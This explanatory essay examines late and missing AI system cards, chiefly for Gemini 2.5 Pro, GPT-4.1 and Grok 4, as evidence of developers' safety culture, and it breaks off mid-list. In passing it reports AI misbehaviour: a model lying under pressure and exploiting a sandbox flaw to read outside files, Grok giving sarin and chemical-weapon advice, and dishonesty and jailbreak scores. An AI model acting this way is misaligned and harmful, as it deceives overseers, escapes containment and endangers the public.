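# Late and missing system cards as a sign of safety culture at AI developers

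## What system cards are and what companies promised to publish

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a developer's public report on an AI model it has released. It covers the model's capabilities and risks, the safety tests that the developer and any outside testers ran, and the safeguards in place. Leading developers usually publish one when they release a model, but sometimes the card comes weeks late or never. The best-known cases are Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025. The documentation lag is the number of days between a model's release and the publication of its card. Anyone can calculate it, so it appeals to people who want to judge a company's attitude to safety from outside. Its strength as evidence depends partly on what system cards are and what companies promised about them.

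### From two pages to three hundred

The idea predates today's chatbots. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. It would have nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They were worried about software that worked well for some people and badly for others. Commercial face recognition, for example, had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and such errors came to light only after the systems were in use. They therefore wanted cards to break down test results by age, race or sex, and they included two samples, one for a smile detector and one for a detector of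 toxic comments. The paper was not about catastrophic risk. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that documentation should accompany a released model, which is hard to read as allowing it to follow some weeks later.

A chatbot, however, also includes the filters, standing instructions and tools that its developer adds to the model, and the risk depends on the whole package. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta formalized this idea as "System-Level Transparency", and the same reasoning lies behind the term "system card". In practice the labels are loose. Google titles its documents model cards, OpenAI and Anthropic title theirs system cards, and the Fortune article *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) treats the two terms as synonyms.

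By 2026 the longest cards were the size of books. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and has results from seven areas of testing before deployment:

- catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons
- cyberattacks
- ordinary harmful requests
- the model's safety when it works as an agent, using tools on its own
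- alignment, roughly whether the model behaves as its developers intend
- the model's own possible welfare
- capabilities

Some of the findings are unflattering. The model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to lie when the harm seemed low. An outside tester caught it exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files elsewhere. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Customers who start using a model before the developer publishes its card don't have this kind of information.

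The card for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, was 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 9 June, has a changelog. Two days after the first version, Anthropic corrected the model's name on several figures and the settings given for one benchmark. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes a notice that the company may also update its cards from time to time. The current text of a card may therefore differ from the version first published.

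Most cards are much less thorough than this, and even a card published on time can contain almost nothing about safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90 per cent of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half.

### Documents that resemble a system card

Developers also publish documents that readers could mistake for system cards. A technical report is a research paper on how the developer built a model and how the model scores on benchmarks, and it may include safety results. Google's short model cards contain what Google DeepMind calls "essential information" on limitations, mitigations and safety performance. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, these cards summarise results that appear in full in separate safety reports. Those reports are part of the company's safety framework, its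 published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, for example, explains how the company worked out scenarios in which the model might help someone cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

Less capable models may get no such report of their own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached none of the framework's critical capability levels, and states that Flash is less capable than Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable usage and for more on known limitations. A Google release can therefore have one safety document, have two with separate dates, or rely partly on another model's documents.

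Anthropic publishes a system card "alongside each model release" and, at intervals, a risk report on all its models together. The Anthropic risk report of August 2026 describes the situation as of 15 July, so the company explains how its September model changes that assessment in the model's system card. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* shares whole passages with the system card that OpenAI put on a separate site for the same model. Anyone measuring how promptly a developer reports on safety has to choose one of these types of document and use it consistently.

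### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The oldest promise relevant to timing dates from 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary commitments. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, describes them as notable for explicitly targeting frontier models, the most capable of their time. Under the sixth commitment, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". A report should include the safety evaluations, the limitations that affect proper use, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

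The commitment has no deadline. The preamble comes closest to setting one, because it gives companies a duty to establish that a product is safe before the public gets it, and this "means" testing the product and publishing the results. One could read that as a duty to publish before release, though the wording does not require that reading. The commitment's stated purpose gives critics of late cards a stronger argument. The companies acknowledged that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and if a report appears a month after release, users spend that month without the information it contains.

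Scope is the other weak point. The commitment applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the commitment covers every later flagship. If it means the day of release, the commitment covers only a model that beats all its rivals, which a company can dispute for nearly any release. Eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023 on different terms. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that these terms compared a new model with the same company's most advanced one. Under that wording, a cheaper model that is less powerful than its maker's best needs no report, whatever it can do. Apple became the 16th signatory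 in July 2024, but xAI never signed.

Wang and colleagues tried to grade all 16 companies against the text of the eight commitments. They found no mechanism for monitoring in it and no criteria clear enough to judge whether a company had met them, so they broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim. Seven of the indicators cover public reporting, but none of those addresses when a report is published. A company could have published months late and still earned full marks, as long as the report was out by the end of 2024, when the researchers stopped collecting data.

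In October 2023 the G7 governments issued their own code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. This voluntary guidance lists eleven actions that organisations "should" take in proportion to the risks. Action 3 includes publishing transparency reports for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems and keeping them up to date. The contents are much the same as those of the White House reports, but the scope is wider because a release does not have to be more powerful than existing models to qualify. The code sets no test for "significant" and no deadline for the reports. According to Nolan and Kahn, Google was among the companies that promised to comply. The Hiroshima AI Process' *Reporting Framework* followed on 7 February 2025, and the first responses, from 19 companies, appeared that April. In these responses companies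 describe their own practices, so they are not a substitute for a report on a particular model.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists xAI among them. The commitments, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), apply to general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Companies had to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and must assess a model's risks before they deploy it. The commitments set no deadline for public reporting of a model's capabilities and limitations, and don't require it before deployment. Such reporting appears in a list of current best practices that the signatories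 affirm. Paragraph VII adds public transparency about how they carry out their risk assessments and other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

A company that publishes its card three weeks late has therefore missed no deadline written in these texts, though one that never publishes a card has broken its promise to the White House if it signed and the model was in scope. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, nonetheless cited the White House and G7 promises when he told Nolan and Kahn that some major labs had failed to make their safety reporting "keep pace with their actual model releases". He seems right about the purpose of the promises, since a report on whether a model is fit for deployment is most useful before deployment, but his case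 is weaker on their wording. Legislators have since set actual deadlines, including in California's SB 53.

### Safety culture and the case for counting

Safety culture means the shared priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. Researchers who study industrial accidents have long held that it matters more than any single faulty part. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) review disasters such as the Challenger explosion and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that people knew of the danger beforehand and did not act on it. They describe constant rush, a preference for "no bad news", and what Diane Vaughan, in her study of Challenger, called the normalization of deviance. This means that people come to accept departures from safe practice because nothing has gone wrong so far. Boeing, under business pressure,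 suppressed many of the safety activities around a new subsystem.

Outsiders cannot directly observe a company's priorities and habits, so assessors use visible acts, such as publishing on time, as evidence of them. These acts are called behavioral indicators. Risk managers also use proxies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers set thresholds on "key risk indicators", which are measurable signals that serve as proxies for a risk, such as a model's performance on specific tasks. A late system card would also be a proxy, but for the state of the organisation rather than the model.

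There are too few catastrophes to test such a proxy by checking whether companies that score badly go on to have more of them. Campos and colleagues note that the American aviation regulator's limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For a single plane, that is less than one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying, far longer than any AI developer's record.

Suppose, for illustration, that each release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe for a careful developer and a 1-in-100 chance for a careless one. After 50 releases, the careful developer has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record and the careless one has about 60 per cent. A clean record is the most likely outcome for both, so it does little to distinguish them. Now suppose the careful developer publishes one system card in ten late and the careless one publishes four in ten late. Over 50 releases,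 that means about five late cards for the careful developer and twenty for the careless one, which is an easy difference to see. Frequent events with dates are useful as evidence because they can reveal such differences. However, the second half of this example assumes that carelessness and lateness go together, which still needs to be proved.

On one reading, late and missing system cards are a sign of weak safety culture. When a rival launches a model, the company releases its own before finishing the tests or the write-up, because safety work gives way under pressure. Bankston drew this conclusion from the missed reports of early 2025, which he blamed on a "competitive rush to dominate the field". Lateness would then be what safety engineers call a hazard, a condition that can lead to an accident even though none has happened yet. If this reading is right, companies with long delays should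 also look worse on other evidence about how they treat safety.

Alternatively, a late card may reflect how a company schedules and labels its products. The company may have finished its tests before release and left only the write-up for later, as a Google spokesperson said of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may call a release experimental or a preview and hold the card back for the final version, or it may think the model too minor to need one. Delays should then follow the labels and the pace of releases, and an assessor could learn little from them about what happens inside the company when a test goes badly. Publishing on time would also be weak evidence, because a company with a poor safety culture can do it too. Kroll and colleagues class model-focused documentation among the "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" of AI safety, which people perform without considering how they lead to safe outcomes.

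## Three disputed releases of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

In the spring and summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a major model without a system card. Google and OpenAI gave quite different reasons and xAI gave none, though critics treated the three releases as much the same offence. The documents published later also differ in how much they reveal about testing.

| Model | Release | First system card | Lag | Other safety documents |
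|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days | 17-page card on 28 April, longer report in late June |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | none planned | no end date | test scores on a website in May |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days | safety framework on 20 August |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March under the label "experimental" and advertised it as beating rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Within days, according to TIME, the company opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". It had not published a card for the model. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had evaluated the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report had still not appeared a week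 later, when Nolan and Kahn published their article.

Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told the technology news site TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had not published a card because the model was an experimental release. She said Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them before the production launch, and only then publishes a card describing the safety tests it has already run. That would be reasonable for a small trial, but this release does not appear to have been limited. Google also departed from the plan by publishing the first card on 16 April, while the model was still a preview. Either the experimental label was never the real reason for the delay, or criticism led Google to publish sooner. Google later changed the label too, renaming the March model from "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)" in a later version of the card.

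The first card was six pages long according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) and eight according to TIME. Kevin Bankston, who had criticised the missing report a week earlier, called the documentation "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He particularly objected to the lack of results from adversarial testing, such as attempts to get bioweapon instructions out of the model. He thought Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, and perhaps not even by mid-April, or might have finished them but adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model reached all Google users.

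Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". It promised to publish a more detailed technical report when the final version came out, and one such report per model family. Bankston took this to mean that versions adapted for uses such as coding or cybersecurity might get no published results of their own, although they can behave very differently from the original model.

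The idea of a new policy fits badly with what TIME reported, since Google's free users already had the model by then. Bankston's suspicion about unfinished tests is harder to dismiss. In the statement of 2 April, the spokesperson named two kinds of test that Google had completed before release, development evaluations and assurance evaluations, but did not mention the tests under the company's safety framework, which are the ones that cover weapons, hacking and loss of control. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025, 9 May version) lists those tests separately from the other two kinds. It gives no dates for them, and it states that tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had given Google confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level.

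That remark makes sense only if the reader knows how the framework works. Google defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It also sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the level itself. Under these rules, Google could have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based on its predecessor's results and tested the new model afterwards. It is not known whether Google did this. Its public statements are consistent with that sequence, but a reader in April would probably have taken them to mean that all the testing was over.

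Google published the details on 28 April, 34 days after the release, in a card expanded to 17 pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels but had crossed the alert threshold for one of them, "Cyber Uplift Level 1". A model at that level helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more, compared with the tools of 2024. Google thought revised models might reach it in the next few months, so it started to test more often and to speed up its work on safeguards. On a new benchmark of hacking skills, the March model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. On an older set it solved only one of the 13 hardest. In biology it gave more detailed and accurate answers than earlier models but could not consistently get a user through the key steps towards a weapon.

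A bank's security team might have wanted to know this in March rather than late April, as might a government official trying to judge how soon criminals would have this kind of help. Someone who uses Gemini to write emails lost nothing by the delay. The warning was about the next few months, and the first of those had passed when Google published the details. The rest of the safety section was less urgent. The main safety limitations Google lists are that the model refuses some harmless requests and can sound "preachy".

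The promised longer report seems to have come in late June, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. But on 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 British parliamentarians, a number that has since grown to 63. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses the company of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. It demands that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, even if the model is labelled "experimental", publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name the agencies and other outside bodies that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

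Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute. It then told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release on 25 March. It also named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

The letter's argument about timing is weak, because the Seoul commitments set no deadline for such reports. Its argument about outside testers is much stronger. Google had promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in its risk assessments. In April it left direct questions about this unanswered, the expanded card mentioned external testers without naming them, and the names came out five months after the release. The institute's late access is probably a worse sign of safety culture than the late card,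 because an outside test that begins after release can still find problems but cannot affect the decision to release.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions on 14 April, two days before Google's first card appeared. At first the models were available only through OpenAI's API, which software developers use to build models into their own products. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, describes them as better than GPT-4o "across the board" and well suited to powering agents.

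The complaint and OpenAI's reply both came the next day. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, who said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would therefore get no card of its own. Google had asked people to wait for a card, but OpenAI had decided that this release did not need one.

OpenAI's reason, as Kahn and Nolan report it, was that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. This is true, but o3 and o4-mini came out on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1, with their own safety report. Against the models OpenAI listed for comparison on 14 April, GPT-4.1's results were mixed. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 48.1 per cent and o3-mini scored 87.3. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6 per cent, ahead of o3-mini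 (49.3), o1 (41.0) and GPT-4.5 (38.0). That was the highest score of any OpenAI model in the comparison, though o3 surpassed it two days later with 69.1.

OpenAI's position rests on a sensible argument. If the company has tested a stronger model for dangerous capabilities and found the risk acceptable, a weaker model should be acceptable too, and a separate report would add little. Google later used similar reasoning for Gemini 3 Flash. But the argument requires the stronger model to be stronger in those dangerous capabilities, and readers need to be able to look up its results. On 14 April, people who wanted to know about GPT-4.1 had no report on o3 to consult, and the latest general-purpose model they could compare it with was weaker. Kahn and Nolan point out that GPT-4o's safety evaluation had found certain risks, all below the level at which OpenAI would consider a model unsafe to release.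 GPT-4.1 was more capable, and without a report nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether its risks had reached that level.

The argument also covers only what a model can do, not how easily users can talk it out of its safety training, and weaker models may be more vulnerable to this. In May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and made the mini version the default for everyone, including free users. Michelle Pokrass, a research lead at the company, wrote that it had planned to offer the model only in the API but that users had asked for it in ChatGPT. OpenAI also launched the Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with its models' scores on several safety tests.

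VentureBeat reviewed GPT-4.1's scores. Most were good, with 0.99 on ordinary requests that the model should refuse, 0.86 on harder ones and 0.96 on human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). But it scored only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, behind both the small GPT-4o-mini and the much stronger o3. It scored 0.71 on a test of whether it follows the developer's instructions when a user's message conflicts with them.

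These last two numbers would have been useful in April to the developers who already had the model. A developer who builds a customer service agent gives it instructions, such as never to reveal another customer's details, and relies on the model to follow them when a user tries to persuade it not to. If 0.71 is a simple pass rate, the model failed in almost three out of ten such conflicts. Developers could have run their own tests, and careful ones presumably did. For about a month, though, they had OpenAI's scores for coding and long documents but not these two.

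None of the results VentureBeat lists is about biological weapons or cyberattacks. The hub therefore provided some of the information a system card would have, but left Kahn and Nolan's question unanswered.

### Grok 4

The circumstances of xAI's release were much worse. On 8 July an earlier version of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Elon Musk presented Grok 4 in a livestream the following evening, according to CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update*. xAI apologised for the posts and later blamed several lines in the chatbot's instructions. In one of these, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, xAI told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

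xAI announced its new model in *Grok 4* (2025), calling it "the most intelligent model in the world", and made it available to subscribers and developers at once. Having made that claim, xAI could hardly have used OpenAI's excuse that the model was not at the frontier, and it did not call the release a preview either. Within a day, on 10 July, Willison (2025) observed in *Grok 4* that the model had no model card, and added that xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on its products.

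Researchers at rival companies soon joined the criticism, in posts collected in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. He called the handling of Grok's safety "completely irresponsible" and objected that xAI had published no system card and no information about tests for dangerous capabilities. He added that the chatbot gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that he could not tell whether it had received any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own, but wrote that they at least did something to assess safety before deployment and documented their findings, while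 xAI did not.

Both men worked for companies that gain when xAI looks bad, but anyone could check that xAI had not published a card. Marks's further claim, that xAI did nothing to assess safety, was a guess about another company's internal work. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, called it "false" that xAI had done no dangerous-capability tests, but he also had an interest and gave no results. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI did not respond when asked whether a card existed or would be published.

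Some of Grok 4's problems were already public. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme and answered with that. When they asked for its view on a political question, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion first. xAI acknowledged both faults and changed the model's instructions. Asking for a surname is an ordinary question, so the first fault suggests that whatever testing took place had not included much ordinary conversation.

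xAI released the card on 20 August, the same day as a new safety framework (xAI, 2025). It was more alarming than the other two companies' documents. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists biology as the area of highest concern. Grok 4 scored 60 per cent through the API and 71 per cent in the consumer version on a test of practical virology, compared with 22.1 per cent for human experts. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the two versions scored 47 and 44 per cent respectively, compared with 38.4 per cent for experts. xAI adds that such scores measure knowledge that could be used for good or ill and do not necessarily mean more risk. It still considered the capability serious enough to install filters against bioweapons requests in all its products, and it rated the overall risk as low "with these mitigations".

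The card does not establish whether the safeguards were in place in July, because xAI reports results for the versions "now available", meaning those of August. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical review of the framework and the card, says that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails when it came out. The review also reports that in a test after the card appeared, the model still complied with a plain request for how to make sarin, a nerve agent. That is hard to reconcile with the card, which reports that Grok 4 answered between zero and one per cent of harmful requests. Some days later it had stopped complying. If the review is right about July, customers had access for six weeks to a model with more practical virology knowledge than the experts and few barriers to sharing it. Of the three cases, this is the strongest example of information that people needed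 on the day of release, although the wider public needed it more than the model's users did.

xAI later deleted a paragraph from the Grok 4 card about tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. AI Lab Watch noticed that the paragraph disappeared on 21 or 22 August. xAI did not announce the change or update the card's date, and its reason for the deletion is unknown. The card still refers to "third-party testing" of the model's hacking abilities but no longer gives the tester's name.

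The new framework also invites suspicion, because xAI published its limit for releasing a model on the same day as Grok 4's score. The framework requires a rate of dishonest answers below 50 per cent on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, and Grok 4's card reported 43 per cent. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI set the limit before it knew the score. AI Lab Watch thinks the limit is far too lax in any case, and doubts that the test has much to do with the risk of losing control of an AI system.

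By September, Microsoft had also criticized Grok 4, despite having a commercial reason not to, since it offers the model to its cloud customers. Its product page, *Grok 4* (2025), warns that in Microsoft's own tests the model was less aligned than others it sells in the same way and scored worse on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

### Three kinds of failure

The distinction Marks drew in July is easy to miss when all three releases are listed together as having late or missing cards. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro but published its card late, and OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 but planned no card. For six weeks, the only public evidence that xAI had tested Grok 4 was an adviser's word.

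Late publication, no publication and no testing differ in who lacks information about a model's safety. When a company tests a model but publishes late, its managers have the results when they decide on the release, and outsiders lack them only for a time. When it plans no card, outsiders never get the results, though the company still knows what it is selling and may have a defensible rule about which models need a report. If a company has not tested at all, nobody knows how safe the model is until people use it. Someone worried about catastrophic risk should be far more concerned about missing tests than about a late report.

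Outsiders cannot easily tell whether each company tested late or only published late. Google may not have completed the framework tests by 25 March. The scores for GPT-4.1 prove that OpenAI had run some safety tests by May, but not that it had run them by 14 April. The Grok 4 card does not state when xAI did its tests, whereas xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, claims that testing came before release. Very likely all three companies did some testing in advance, but an outsider cannot establish that any of them had completed the tests for the most dangerous capabilities by the day of release.

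In early August, Grok 4 had no card and looked like a model that nobody had tested. Once xAI published the card on 20 August, it looked like a model whose card was six weeks late, though xAI's conduct in July hadn't changed. The length of a delay doesn't show the reason for it. Grok 4's card took 42 days, about twice the 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 has no delay to compare because it has no card.

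### Why these releases attracted attention

People know about these three releases because of problems with their system cards. Cards published on time don't make news, so press reports and open letters cannot show how often cards are late or which company is late most often. A developer with one late card might face the same criticism whether it has made two releases or thirty.

The amount of attention a release attracts is also a poor guide to its developer's safety culture. OpenAI released its research tool Deep Research in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same lag, but the parliamentarians wrote to Google. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was worried about other companies as well and had chosen Google because Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, was close by. Grok 4 would surely have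 attracted less criticism if its predecessor had not praised Hitler the day before.

Reports written during a dispute also get dates wrong. TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had yet to publish any safety report for Grok 4, but xAI's card is dated nine days earlier. PauseAI UK wrote in its letter that Google's card appeared a month after the release, but it appeared after 22 days. These errors matter little to the argument, but either one would make a measure based on days of delay inaccurate.

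The biggest gap in the three stories is motive. Bankston inferred haste as an outsider, and Doshi and Amdo spoke for their employers. Nobody who was present when Google, OpenAI or xAI decided to release a model without a card has publicly explained how the decision came about.

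## How to measure documentation lag

The documentation lag of a release is a subtraction:

lag = publication date of the system card − release date of the model

A lag of zero means the card came out on the day of the release, and a negative lag means it came out earlier. Developers often release and document a model in stages, so anyone measuring the lag has to choose which stage of the release and which stage of the documentation to use. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the measured delay can be almost three months or none, depending on that choice.

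### When the clock starts

A model usually has users well before its developer calls it finished. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a study of how much AI developers disclose, describes the typical stages of a release: internal deployment, testing by trusted outsiders, trials with some users, availability in certain products and countries, and general availability. Only seven of the 13 developers in the index disclose the stages of their own model's release.

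There are good reasons to measure documentation lag from the start of internal use. A company's staff may rely on a model before any customer does, and a model could sabotage its developer's research before it is publicly released. But outsiders rarely learn when internal use began, so they usually can't calculate the lag from that date.

Announcements are easier to date. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses the day each developer announced a model on its web page. That makes sense for investors, who can act on the news at once, but users can't rely on a model until it is available.

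Copying release dates from an existing collection can distort the measured lag, even if those dates are fine for a history of the field. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) orders models by their earliest verifiable public date and accepts a model card as the source of that date. When the date comes from the model card, the calculated lag is always zero. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, keeps a database of more than 3,700 models with a single field for the "publication, announcement, or release date", so the date recorded there may not be the release date.

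Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, have two plausible release dates. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on hosted servers when it announced the model in July 2026, and released the weights eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). A card published with the weights would have been on time for people who downloaded the model, but eleven days late for users of the hosted version. The paper recommends recording four dates for each model: announcement, hosted availability, availability of the weights, and deployment by particular kinds of user. Outsiders will struggle to find the last date, but the other three are easy to record.

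A closed model can also reach different groups at different times. According to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company offered the model through its API and in coding tools, and planned to add it to its consumer apps later. A card published between the two releases would be late for developers but early for users of the consumer apps.

The best default is to count lag from the first day that people outside the company and its testers can use the model. Outsiders can observe that date, and the company can't change it by relabeling the release. But this method treats a small trial the same as a launch to hundreds of millions of people, so a careful count should also note who had access. Legal definitions of deployment vary, so a card that is late by this measure may still be legal.

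### The choices applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro

The documentation lag for Gemini 2.5 Pro has at least two possible starting dates and three possible stopping dates. On 25 March 2025, developers could use the model in Google AI Studio and paying subscribers in the Gemini app (Kavukcuoglu, 2025, *Gemini 2.5*). Customers of Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, had to wait. On 17 June, Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025, *Gemini 2.5*) declared the model "generally available and stable".

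| Clock starts | First card (16 April) | Expanded card (28 April) | Technical report (17 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside users, 25 March | 22 days | 34 days | 84 days |
| General release, 17 June | −62 days | −50 days | 0 days |

The date of the technical report is the least certain of these. The table uses 17 June because Google's post about the general release, *We’re expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, refers readers to the latest technical report. But Google could have added that reference later, since it edited its March announcement a day after publishing it, and Nolan's article places the longer report in late June. The lag could be up to two weeks longer than 84 days.

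The table shows why press accounts of the same delay differ. Kahn and Nolan wrote in April that the card had come three weeks after the model, and Fortune (2025) still used that figure in August. TIME counted 22 days to the first card but "over a month" until Google published detailed information on its safety tests. Counting to the full technical report would give "almost three months", which is also correct. Journalists' names for the documents may not match Google's. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, called the short April card a "technical report", the term Google was reserving for the long document still to come.

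There are two good reasons not to count the lag from the general release on 17 June, which would make Google look punctual, or even two months early. First, a company could call a model a "preview" for as long as it liked, and no lag would ever be counted. Second, the model had changed. The generally available version was the preview of early June, which Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)* lists as a separate model dated 5 June, and which people had already been using for 12 days. The version that Google released in March never became the stable product, so a lag from 17 June to the first card would compare one model's release date with the publication date of another model's card.

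Free users got the model some days after subscribers, so the lag could also be measured from that later date. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* confirms the month but not the day, so the card came between 16 and 21 days after free users got access.

The publication date of the first card is the sensible default end date for measuring lag, because nearly every developer has a document of that kind. But a six-page card counts the same as a 300-page one, so it is worth also recording the day the developer first publishes results for the most severe risks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that was 28 April, which gives a lag of 34 days, the more useful figure for someone worried about catastrophe.

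### Which releases count

A company's rate of late or missing cards also depends on what counts as a release. In one week of April 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions without a card, then o3 and o4-mini with a shared system card. If each model counts as a release, three of the five had no card, or 60 per cent. If each launch counts as one release, the rate is 50 per cent. If only frontier models count, and one accepts OpenAI's view that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, the rate is zero.

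The narrowest denominator is one flagship model per company. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), which contains the company reports behind the transparency index, covers o3 for OpenAI and Grok 3 for xAI. It omits GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, so a count based on it would include only one of the three disputed releases of 2025, Gemini 2.5. Companies are also most likely to document their flagships well, because they know people will look.

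Restricting the count to frontier models shifts the argument to the definition of "frontier". Epoch AI's website has two definitions. Its documentation defines frontier models as those in the top five by training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) at the time of release, while *Data on AI Models* uses the top ten. Either definition is hard to apply to closed models, since Epoch AI has a compute figure for only 38 per cent of the models in its database. Epoch AI marks 138 models as frontier and 1,128 as "notable", a looser category that includes any model with a training cost above a million dollars.

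Names are a cruder guide than compute, but anyone can read them, so two people are more likely to agree. The following rules rely on names:

- All models that a developer launches in one announcement count as one release.
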